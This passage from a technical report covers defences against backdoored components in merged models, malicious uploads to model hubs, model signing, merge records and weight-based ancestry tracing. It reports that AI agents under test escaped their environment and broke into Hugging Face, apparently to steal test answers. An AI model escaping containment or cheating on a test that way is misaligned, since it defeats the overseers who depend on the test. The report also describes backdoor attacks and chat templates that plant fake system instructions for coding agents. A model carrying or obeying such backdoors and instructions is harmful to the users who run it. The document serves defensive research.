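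For a real model, a search looks for an arrangement in which connected matrices come from different sources. The search depends only on the architecture, so it has to run only once for all models that share one. That run takes 2.6 hours, and each later merge takes 16 seconds. The method then builds several candidates and uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to pick the one that looks least backdoored.

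The table shows attack success rates for pairs of film-review classifiers based on RoBERTa-large. Where both models had a backdoor, the rate is the average for the two triggers.

| Models combined | Plain averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-word backdoor and a clean model | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Rare-word and inserted-sentence backdoors | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Rare-word and sentence-structure backdoors | 46.4% | 34.1% |
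| Rare-word and synonym backdoors | 62.2% | 40.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 96.0% and 96.3% in every case, so this repair barely reduced usefulness. The backdoors were still far from removed in the last two pairs. On image classifiers the gains varied more. Switching cut the backdoor's success rate from 39.6% to 18.5% for one pair, but made little difference for another that averaging had already made nearly safe. Switching also did better than averaging when both models had the same backdoor.

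All these models were classifiers, and Li and colleagues mostly used ordinary poisoning attacks. They also tested an attacker who knew which matrices the defence would take from the malicious model and poisoned only those. Running the search again found a different arrangement that still worked. But they did not test attacks designed to survive merging in general. BadMerging would be a harder test, since its trigger already works to some extent on the base model, and switching leaves the base weights in place. The method also needs at least two models for the same or closely related tasks, so an assembler combining one mathematics model with one medical model could not use it.

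### Subtracting a backdoor vector

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treat a backdoor as a task vector in its own right. They define the backdoor vector as the difference between two models fine-tuned from one base on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without it:

$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}} .$$

This is the same difference that the LoBAM attack enlarges. Adding $v$ to a clean model plants the backdoor, and the attack gets stronger as its coefficient rises. Subtracting $v$ should therefore remove the backdoor. But an assembler doesn't have the clean twin of a stranger's model, so the repair has to use an estimate $\hat v$:

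$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda\,\hat v .$$

Suppose only two directions in the weights matter, one for the useful skill and one for the backdoor. Merging has moved the model by (4, 2) from the base, or 4 units of skill and 2 of backdoor. The true backdoor vector is (0, 2), and subtracting it leaves (4, 0), which removes the backdoor and keeps all the skill. The table shows the results of subtracting estimates of that vector that have the same length but point in other directions.

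| Estimate | Cosine similarity to the true vector | Model after one subtraction | Skill left once the backdoor is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 0.8 | (2.8, 0.4) | 2.5 |
| (1.6, 1.2) | 0.6 | (2.4, 0.8) | 1.3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 2) | Never gone |

If the backdoor has size $b$ and the estimate of its direction is off by an angle $\varphi$, removing the whole backdoor also removes $b\tan\varphi$ of the skill. In the last row, the subtraction destroys half the skill and leaves the backdoor untouched. The example is pessimistic because the whole error lies along the direction of the useful skill. A real model has a huge number of directions, and part of the error will lie along ones that affect neither the skill nor the backdoor.

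*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) shows how well subtraction works with a good estimate. The defender, who is assumed to know the trigger, trains the backdoored model a little further on triggered images and uses the resulting change in the weights as the estimate. For three standard attacks on three image datasets, subtracting this estimate lowered the attacks' success rates from 91–100% to below 2%, and the models kept 95–99% of their accuracy. The paper also reports removing BadMerging backdoors from merged models with almost no loss of accuracy.

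A worse estimate lowered accuracy more. In a scene classifier with one kind of trigger, an estimate made from the same dataset reduced the attack's success rate to zero and lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 73.4%. An estimate from another dataset, where the same trigger led to a different label, left the success rate at 5.1% and lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also replaced the known trigger with one that a detection tool had reconstructed. This worked against three attacks on CLIP, but the tool could not find the trigger of a fourth, BadCLIP, which was designed for that model. They conclude that backdoors in CLIP are largely separable from its useful knowledge, which would make finding the right direction the harder problem.

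Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that requires no knowledge of the attack. The defender plants a simple backdoor, triggered by a white square, in their own model and subtracts that backdoor's vector from the merged model. The method depends on different backdoors having similar vectors. Vectors from BadMerging and the simpler BadNets attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.67, depending on the dataset.

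The tests of the defence used averages of ten image classifiers for the same task, one of them attacked with BadMerging. On one dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 84.0% to 66.8%, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. On another, the success rate fell from 27.3% to 20.7%. Against a stronger attack, which combined several backdoor vectors into one, the defence was nearly useless on the first dataset, where the success rate fell only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

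The defence reduced accuracy much more in a merge of six models trained on different tasks. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Parameters to Feature Space* that it cut BadMerging's success rate from 98.4% to 64.2% but lowered average accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. They attribute this to overlap between backdoor weights and useful ones. A merge of ten models that share one skill can probably tolerate an imprecise subtraction better than a merge of six models with different skills.

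### Adding a component that counteracts the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues designed their own method, Linear Feature Path Minimization, to avoid subtracting anything so directly. It trains one more component, an anti-backdoor model, and merges it with the suspect model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{anti}} .$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair. The defender needs a set of labelled images, which do not have to come from the components' tasks. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. The method works in three steps:

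1. It divides the merged model's internal representation of each image into a part that determines the correct class and a remainder.
2. It learns a disturbance to the image that strongly changes the remainder but hardly affects the first part. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. It trains the anti-backdoor model to classify disturbed images correctly, both by itself and when mixed with the suspect model in various proportions.

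The third step would be slow if every proportion required a new merge. Zhu and colleagues rely on an approximation called cross-task linearity. For two models fine-tuned from the same base, the internal features $f$ of a weighted average are close to the weighted average of their features:

$$f\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big) \approx (1-\alpha)f(\theta_1)+\alpha f(\theta_2).$$

The training can therefore mix the two models' features without changing their weights. The possible error grows with the square of the distance between the models and is largest when they are mixed in equal proportions.

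Zhu and colleagues tested the method on merges of six CLIP classifiers. The table also includes SAM and PAM, two general fine-tuning methods that make a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the average accuracy, both in per cent. In the last column, the attacker knew how the new defence worked and trained the backdoor to resist it.

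| Repair | BadMerging | LoBAM | Adapted BadMerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 / 63.6 | 86.1 / 58.4 | 100.0 / 62.7 |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 64.2 / 42.9 | 8.6 / 38.8 | 80.1 / 44.0 |
| SAM | 10.0 / 40.6 | 3.2 / 53.7 | 32.3 / 41.1 |
| PAM | 4.4 / 46.7 | 3.1 / 52.2 | 18.1 / 49.1 |
| Linear Feature Path Minimization | 0.5 / 58.7 | 3.8 / 54.5 | 2.4 / 57.1 |

None of these repairs requires knowing the trigger. Linear Feature Path Minimization worked best against BadMerging, even when the attacker had prepared for this defense. It outperformed SAM and PAM by a large margin against BadMerging, but by very little against LoBAM.

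Repairing the model against BadMerging lowered accuracy by about five points on average, but the loss varied widely by task. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on road signs, but by less than three points on each of the other four tasks. An assembler who cared mainly about road signs might reject the repaired model.

### Repairing models that generate text

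All four methods were tested on classifiers. Only module switching was tried on language models, and those models only classified text. The repairs therefore remain untested against attacks built for merged language models, such as Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge.

Work on single chat models suggests that a backdoor can be largely removed with little loss of general ability. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. Its method, NEEDLE, compares the model's internal activations with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction, then edits the weights so that the layers no longer produce output in that direction. The average success rate of six backdoors fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on a small Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% on a small Qwen model. General ability fell by less than 1% on both.

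The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. On Gemma, removing one backdoor without accounting for this overlap increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions during the edit, which limited the increase to about 6 points. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this kind of damage, so anyone who repairs a chat model needs to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

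These methods may not work at all on some faults. Li and colleagues' TrojanMerge paper points out that BadMerging and Merge Hijacking both leave recognisable signs in the input, such as a visible patch or particular words. TrojanMerge has no trigger, so a method that imitates a trigger's effect has little to imitate. Safety training would be a more natural remedy, although in mixtures of experts, the version that needs little compute largely failed once two experts were poisoned.

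### Fine-tuning the model or leaving a component out

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest alternative, but its results vary widely. In Kim and colleagues' tests, average attack success rates after fine-tuning were still 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. The standard deviations were above 40 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the backdoor. RogueMerge's backdoor also survived when researchers fine-tuned the malicious component before merging.

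Abdelraheem and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 clean images cut one attack's success rate from 99.7% to 2.0% but lowered accuracy by about ten points. On a larger version of CLIP, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 93.3% of the time after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes most sense for an assembler who was going to do it anyway. The assembler can't measure the attack success rate, so fine-tuning is a poor reason to start trusting a suspect model.

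Leaving out the bad component requires no estimate of the backdoor, but the assembler must know which component to drop and still have the other components. The loss of accuracy can be small. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, the attacker supplied the component for CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday pictures, and the merged model classified 68.0% correctly. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured 62.5% for the unmodified CLIP model. Dropping the component would therefore lower accuracy by roughly six points on that task, or one point averaged over six tasks, compared with five for Linear Feature Path Minimization.

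Dropping the component does not fully stop BadMerging, however, because the attack's trigger pattern makes merged models misclassify some images even without the backdoor. Linear Feature Path Minimization reduced the attack's success rate to 0.5%, so it may be worth the extra loss of accuracy for an image classifier facing this kind of attack. It is also the better choice when several components are suspect or when only the finished merge is available.

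Module switching is worth trying when the assembler has two or more classifiers for the same task, since it reduces accuracy only slightly. For a merged chat model, replacing the suspect component with another for the same skill is usually better. Merging again takes little computation, and no repair for unknown triggers has yet worked in a published test on text generation.

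## What model hubs scan, sign and record

An assembler who can't reliably find or remove a backdoor has good reason to want model hubs to keep trojaned components out. Security researchers find harmful uploads on hubs, but in the cases that became public in November 2026, the uploaders had hidden malicious code or instructions in the model files rather than backdoors in the weights.

### Malicious uploads found in November 2026

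Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan, on 26 November, found five malicious models from two uploaders, or about one repository in 650,000. The five had 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of victims is unknown and may be much lower.

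All five models were in GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Both uploaders had tampered with the templates.

One of them, Mir2k, uploaded two models advertised as uncensored and appended a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely to each file. Software that runs GGUF models never reads past the end of the weights, so at first the program did nothing. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the templates so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracts the program from the model file and starts it. Mir2k had compressed the program in one of the files, which removed the patterns that antivirus engines look for.

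The other uploader, timdedid, targeted coding agents, which can run commands. When the user's message contains a certain phrase, the template inserts a fake system instruction to download and run a script. To the user, this looks the same as a backdoor in the weights, because in both cases a trigger produces hidden behaviour. But anyone who opens the template can read the instruction, and replacing the template removes it without changing the model.

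Merging would remove Mir2k's hidden program, because merging software reads the weights and writes them to a new file. A poisoned template could survive if the assembler copied the chat settings from the infected component. Safetensors models are also exposed to poisoned templates. The format does not allow extra bytes after the weights, but the template is in a separate file that the format does not protect.

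Two days before the scan, an AI agent had uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model containing a program that steals passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the security company JFrog's findings. The agent had put the malicious code in Python files that run if the user allows it, in two pickle files and in the chat template. Current versions of the usual loading software block the pickle and template attacks by default.

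The program first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the agent's machine, and published secrets belonging to the agent, including a database password. The uploader then renamed the account and published a second model about five hours after the first attempt. The second model contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to check, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Düzgün's later scan missed these repositories because it counted only what was still online.

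### What an empty record would mean

Neither investigation could have found a backdoor in a model's weights. Düzgün's tool checks templates and looks for stray bytes, and the uploads JFrog examined had no working weights.

Even if nobody had ever confirmed a weight backdoor in a public model, that would be weak evidence that there are none. Malicious code leaves traces that investigators know how to follow, such as a network connection or a familiar piece of malware. A weight backdoor leaves only an odd answer, which the user may take for an ordinary mistake. Suppose each weight backdoor on the hubs has a 1% chance of coming to light. The chance that 300 of them would all go unnoticed is

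$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\% ,$$

so an empty record would be good evidence only against numbers above about 300. If the chance of discovery were 0.1%, the limit would be about 3,000.

An empty record would more likely reflect what attackers currently prefer. Code that steals passwords can work as soon as someone loads the file, while a weight backdoor works only if someone puts the component into a model, people use that model, and the trigger reaches it. Most thieves would therefore choose the code, but an attacker who wanted to get past one organisation's content filter might choose the backdoor.

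### What scanners can read

Hub scanners recognise content with a fixed meaning. A pickle file, for example, is a list of instructions, so a scanner can work out which functions the file would call without having to run it. The table shows what a scanner can check in each part of an upload.

| Part of the upload | Possible harm | What a scanner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Runs code when someone loads it | Which functions it calls |
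| Python files | Run code if the user allows it | Suspicious commands, known malware |
| Chat template | Adds hidden instructions to a conversation | Text that the template inserts |
| Bytes after the weights | Store a program for later use | Whether the file is longer than its header implies |
| Weights | Contain a backdoor | Whether the numbers are in a valid format |

Hugging Face also uses outside scanners. The security company HiddenLayer studied a group of repositories and reports that Hugging Face sent every file in them to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines.

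Antivirus engines work well against malware that criminals reuse, because copies of a program share recognisable byte sequences. Two backdoored adapters with the same trigger and behaviour may share none. If the attacker trains them with different random seeds, their weights will differ throughout. A single weight also has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends on the input and on billions of other weights. Detectors that look for statistical signs of a backdoor need calibrating for each base model, and a hub that ran one on every upload would get mostly false alarms.

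Hubs also act on what uploaders write about their models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's refusals. In early October, Hugging Face took down one that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, including others by the same uploader. The company's policy prohibits models designed for attacks, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for them. Moderation based on descriptions cannot catch a trojaned component, because its uploader describes it as something harmless.

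### How signing works

Signing a model doesn't involve judging its contents. It lets users check that the files they download are the ones that a particular publisher released. The main standard is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation developed with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the process in more detail:

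1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
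3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher has. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature against the publisher's public key or certificate.
5. It then recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.

If the manifest $M$ lists the hashes $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and the downloaded files are $f_1,\dots,f_n$, the model passes when

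$$\text{Verify}(M, \text{signature}, \text{public key}) = \text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad H(f_i) = h_i \text{ for every } i .$$

Hashing each file separately saves time with large models because a computer can hash several files at once. It also lets users verify only the files they need. If a model is published in both safetensors and pickle formats, someone who wants the safetensors version can verify it without downloading the pickle files.

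Suppose a developer called Alice signs an adapter and uploads it. The table shows how the check would turn out in several situations.

| What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes one weight in the hub's copy | Fails, because a hash no longer matches |
| The intruder also changes the hash in the manifest | Fails, because the signature no longer matches the manifest |
| The intruder signs the new manifest with another key | Fails if the user requires Alice's signature, passes if the user accepts anyone's |
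| The intruder steals Alice's private key and signs with it | Passes |
| Alice plants a backdoor before signing | Passes |
| Alice unknowingly trains on poisoned data | Passes |

A valid signature therefore proves that someone with control of Alice's signing identity approved these exact files, but not that the weights are safe. CoSAI says that a signature doesn't prove a model's performance, fairness or robustness either, and tells publishers to test their models as well as sign them. Its claim that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is less careful, because a signature is evidence of who released a model and could just as easily help someone hold the publisher responsible.

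Mir2k could have signed both infected models and signed them again after rewriting the templates, and all the signatures would have been valid. Users who had recorded the original hashes would at least have noticed the change. Keeping the older version would have protected them from the command in the new template, but that version already contained the hidden program.

Signing gives better protection against the LoRATK attack, in which the attacker adds a backdoor to somebody else's adapter and uploads the result. The altered copy can't carry the original author's signature. But the attacker can sign it under another name and present it as an improved version, so signing protects only users who insist on the original author's signature.

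### Who holds the key

A publisher who keeps a private key for years risks having it stolen. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates instead. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records every signature, so a company can see if anyone has signed a model in its name without permission. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

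This moves the risk from the key to the account. An intruder who takes over Alice's login could obtain a certificate in her name. The certificate would appear in the log, but that helps only if Alice or somebody else checks.

A signature also helps only if the signer's identity tells the user something about whether to trust them. A well-known company risks its reputation when it signs a model. CoSAI's approach depends on this, since it expects users to stop trusting a publisher found to have made false claims. An anonymous uploader has little reputation to lose and can open another account. The account that JFrog investigated changed its name within hours.

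Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tried signing each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Developers didn't have to learn new tools, which matters because most people who publish adapters are unlikely to manage signing keys.

The drawback is that the hub both vouches for the uploader's identity and requests the signature. CoSAI says signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model, which is true if publishers sign on their own computers with an identity the hub does not control. When the hub does the signing, an intruder who controlled its login and signing systems could replace a model and sign the replacement in the uploader's name. A signature made at upload also can't reveal changes made between the end of training and the upload, so CoSAI recommends signing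 as soon as training ends and again at publication.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions. They entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, then collected passwords and keys that let them move further into the company's network.

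Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company's fuller account on 27 July reported that the agents had accessed the contents of five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

The agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's own source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they opened a pull request to probe the company's build system. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes, and its published software packages matched their expected hashes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against combining these facts into one reassurance, since the absence of a bad package does not mean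 that the agents lacked write access.

Hugging Face could check its packages because it had a list of hashes to compare them with. Publishers can allow the same check on a model by signing it before they upload it. After the break-in, anyone could have downloaded a signed model and verified it without relying on the company's investigation. Users of an unsigned model could have checked it only if they had an older copy or had recorded its hashes.

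The agents were looking for test answers and apparently had no interest in changing models. An intruder who gained write access to model storage could do far more damage, especially by altering a popular base model. Everyone who merged components into the altered copy would be building on tampered weights, even if every component they added was clean. The publisher's own signature on the base model would expose the tampering, but only to assemblers who checked it.

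### Signatures do not survive a merge

Merging produces new weights in a new file, whose hash matches none of the components' manifests. An assembler can verify every component before the merge, but people who download only the result can't repeat that check. Whether they can still verify anything depends on how the assembler combined the parts.

| Kind of assembly | What a user can still verify |
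|---|---|
| Adapter kept as a separate file | The base model's signature and the adapter's |
| Adapter added permanently to the base model | Only the assembler's signature |
| Merged checkpoints | Only the assembler's signature |
| Experts copied unchanged into a mixture | The assembler's signature, and the copied weights if the user has the original components |

Keeping adapters separate therefore has a security benefit as well as making them easy to swap. A manifest for a mixture of experts could offer a similar benefit if it listed a hash for each weight matrix as well as each file. Users could then confirm that an expert's feed-forward matrices were identical to those in a signed component. This check would fail for the attention matrices, because they are averaged, and for the experts too if the model was trained after assembly.

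### What a merge record should contain

The assembler can sign the merged model, but that signature proves only who made it. To show what went into it, the assembler also needs to publish a record detailed enough for somebody else to repeat the merge. It should include:

- the hash of the base model and of every component;
- each component's coefficient;
- the merging method and its settings, such as the share of changes that TIES keeps;
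- the version of the merging software and the numerical precision it used;
- the random seed, if the method deletes changes at random as DARE does;
- the source of the tokenizer and the chat template;
- the hash of the finished model.

For adapters, the record also has to include whether the software added the products or the factors, since these give different models. For a mixture of experts, it has to include the gating weights or the exact procedure that produced them. If the assembler trained the mixture afterwards, repeating the work would require the training data and a lot of computation. The record could then include the hash of the model before training, so that others could at least check the assembly up to that point.

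Records need hashes as well as names because an uploader can rename an account, as the uploader in JFrog's report did, or replace a file and keep its name. A record that lists only "medical-adapter" does not identify which version the assembler used.

Anyone with the record and the components can run the merge again. If the result matches the finished weights, the model contains only the listed components, combined in the stated way. A secretly added component or a later edit to the weights would produce a mismatch. Five components and a base model, each with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes per weight, total about 96 gigabytes. That is a large download for most users, but a hub already has the files and could repeat the merge itself.

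Two untampered runs of the same merge may still differ slightly because computers round numbers. In bfloat16, a common format for model weights, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a merge adds two changes of 0.003 to a weight of 1. If the software adds them one at a time and rounds after each step, the result stays at 1. If it adds the changes together first, their total of 0.006 is large enough to round the result up to 1.0078. Using the same software version and settings should remove most such differences. A checker who instead accepts small mismatches has to keep the tolerance very low, because the changes that contain a backdoor may be small too.

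A merge that contained the SMOKE component would match its record exactly when recomputed and still have the backdoor, so a successful recomputation doesn't show that the components are safe.

### Using the records after a discovery

The records are most useful when someone discovers a bad component. A hub could search for the component's hash to find every merge that declared it, then search for those merges' hashes to find models built from them. Assemblers could then rebuild their models without the component.

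The coefficients would help to decide which models to check first. Suppose a trojaned component has a coefficient of 0.5 in one merge, and another assembler gives that merged model a coefficient of 0.5 in a second merge. If both used Task Arithmetic with the same base, the component's total coefficient in the second model is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25 .$$

In equal-weight averages of Qwen models, SMOKE mostly worked at a coefficient of 0.5 and mostly failed at 0.25, so a merge at 0.5 would be more urgent to investigate. A merge at 0.25 might still be dangerous, particularly if the attacker designed the backdoor for small coefficients.

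This search depends on people having published complete records and on hubs keeping the hashes of models they remove. If a hub deletes a malicious component and all records of it, nobody can identify or rebuild the merges that used it. Hubs could keep a copy of the file for investigators without letting the public download it.

### What the guidance covers

CoSAI's guidance has a suitable place for merge records. Besides claims that a file has not changed, it describes signed provenance claims, which state what process produced a model and from what inputs. For a merge, the process is the method with its settings and coefficients, and the inputs are the component hashes. The guidance defines three levels of maturity:

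1. Signatures on individual models.
2. Signatures that link each model to those it depends on.
3. Structured records of how developers made a model, which an organisation can check automatically against its own rules.

The guidance says publishers must sign any model they derive from another. It lists fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation and "any other technique", so it covers merging and adapters only by implication. It does not list what a merge record should contain. In its example of lineage, a modified model gets an additional signature, which suits a fine-tune with one parent better than a merge with five.

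A complete record is harder to achieve when a model has several parents. If half of all components had signed records and assemblers chose components without regard to signing, only about 3% of five-component merges would have signed records for every part ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$). CoSAI recognises the general problem and recommends systems that can still verify part of a model's history when the rest is missing. But a partial record can mislead on security, since an undocumented component may be the trojaned one.

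CoSAI also allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a safety test. A true claim about a component can give false confidence about a merge that includes it. For example, it would be true to claim that the SMOKE component refused every harmful request in a test, and a similar claim about either adapter in *Colluding LoRA* would also be true. Anyone who makes a claim about a finished model should therefore have tested that model, not its parts.

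Other parties can add signed claims. A hub could recompute a merge and sign a statement that the result matched the published model. Users would then not have to rely only on the assembler's claim.

Much of the support for recording a model's provenance was still planned when the standards came out. In the OMS format, the space for extra information about a model was reserved for future use. Sigstore described trusted provenance as a future step, and OpenSSF's account of the Kaggle trial included AI bills of materials, which list a system's components, among its future plans. OMS could already be used to prove that files had not changed, but an assembler who wanted to publish a signed merge record had to design most of the record.

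### Who signs models

NVIDIA's catalogue is the clearest example of routine signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025. The catalogue marks signed versions with a badge, and users can check the signatures with free software and NVIDIA's public certificate.

One of the signed models NVIDIA describes is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that a user has the files NVIDIA published. To confirm that these are the weights Meta released, the user would need a signature from Meta or a comparison with Meta's own files. This difference matters to anyone who relies on a redistributed base model.

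The other well-documented case, Kaggle's, was a trial. Neither case resembles Hugging Face, where strangers publish most of the parts that community assemblers use. A company that signs its own models controls the whole process, but a hub with millions of models would have to persuade uploaders to sign or, as Kaggle did, sign for them.

NVIDIA may soon run both kinds of site. On 3 September 2026, Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to models from every developer and says that NVIDIA can help improve safety and model evaluation, but the announcement contains no commitment on signing, malware scanning or merge records. NVIDIA signs its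 own models and so has the experience to introduce signing on Hugging Face, but this practice would not help users decide which unfamiliar publishers to trust.

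## Working out a model's ancestry from its weights

A hub that discovers a trojaned component can look up the models that declared it as a parent, but Hugging Face's field for naming a base model is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of models on the site documented no parent. Some presumably have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. Still, if uploaders declared only 40% of parents, a search through declared links would reach the end of a three-step chain about 6% of the time ($0.4^3$).

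A model's declared parents can also be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes an adapter whose Hugging Face page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, while its configuration file named Llama 3 as the base. Comparing the page with the file was enough to catch this mistake, but it would not catch one where both gave the same wrong base.

These gaps matter more for open models than for models that a company runs itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights, and that long supply chains make it easier for one participant to introduce a backdoor. By the time somebody finds a trojaned component, its descendants may already be in use under other names. But fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a model's weights still resemble those of its ancestors.

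### How modelDNA identifies a parent

modelDNA is a free tool, released in July 2026, that estimates which base model a published model came from. It works in six steps:

1. It reads the header of the model file, which lists the position and size of every weight matrix.
2. In each large matrix, it selects 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. The positions look random but depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so they are the same in any two models with matching shapes.
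3. It downloads those blocks, along with some small sets of weights that it reads in full. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and 100–300 megabytes, compared with 15 gigabytes for the whole file.
4. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models. It checks how similar the sampled weights are, how their spread varies from layer to layer, whether the small sets match, and whether the matrices have similar singular values.
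5. It combines these comparisons into a probability that the model descends from each base.
6. It gives one of eight verdicts, such as "fine-tune", "quantised copy", "likely merge" or "no match". A probability of at least 90% counts as a match, and one between 50% and 90% is inconclusive.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose parents the developers had documented. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in the scored test. None of 107 comparisons with a wrong parent reached the 90% threshold, and the highest was 66%. Because the test was small, the true false-match rate could still be almost 3%.

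The test also left out incorrect candidates from the same family as the true parent, because those models are related. That was reasonable for identifying a base model, but tracing a trojaned component is harder because an investigator looking for merges that contain one particular Mistral fine-tune has to separate them from merges that contain only other Mistral fine-tunes.

The automatic scan reports a likely merge only when a model matches bases from two different families, but people normally merge models that share a base. For example, the scan identified the family of AlphaMonarch-7B but did not flag a merge, although the model descends from a merge of Mistral fine-tunes. The scan also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

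Bin Adil and Aamir set the tool's thresholds to avoid false accusations of copying, and accept that it will miss some descendants. Someone tracing a backdoor should also investigate the inconclusive results, because a missed descendant leaves a dangerous model in circulation, while a false match only leads to an unnecessary scan.

### Taking a merge apart

To find out what went into a merge, the user gives modelDNA a list of possible parents. Suppose the tool samples three weights from each model. One parent has the values (2, 0, 1) and the other has (0, 4, 1). A merge with 75% of the first and 25% of the second has

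$$0.75\,(2,0,1) + 0.25\,(0,4,1) = (1.5,\,1,\,1).$$

Someone who knows only the three samples can work out both coefficients. The first value gives $2a = 1.5$, so the first parent's coefficient $a$ is 0.75. The second gives $4b = 1$, so $b$ is 0.25. The third value confirms the answer, because $a + b = 1$.

Suppose the merged model's sample is (1.5, 1, 1.4). No mixture of the two parents can produce the 1.4, because both have a 1 in that position and the coefficients must add up to one. The best fit is still 75/25, with an error of 0.4 left over. An undeclared third parent could explain the error. For example, a parent with the sample (1.5, 1, 5) that made up 10% of the merge would give exactly (1.5, 1, 1.4). But the assembler could also have fine-tuned the model after merging, so a leftover error justifies investigation but doesn't prove there is a hidden component.

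Real merges give the tool about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix. The parents are nearly identical, since they share a base, and fitting their raw weights directly gives unreliable coefficients. modelDNA therefore subtracts one model $x_0$, usually the base, from all the others:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0).$$

Here $y$ is the merged model's sample, $x_i$ is the sample from possible parent $i$, and $\beta_i$ is that parent's coefficient. If $x_0$ is the base model's sample, the differences on the right are sampled task vectors. Task vectors from separate training runs usually point in very different directions, which makes the coefficients much easier to tell apart.

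For a public merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the fit gave overall coefficients of 0.644 and 0.356. The merge's published settings varied the mixture from layer to layer, and the tool recovered this pattern too, with a correlation of 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices.

### TIES, DARE and missing parents

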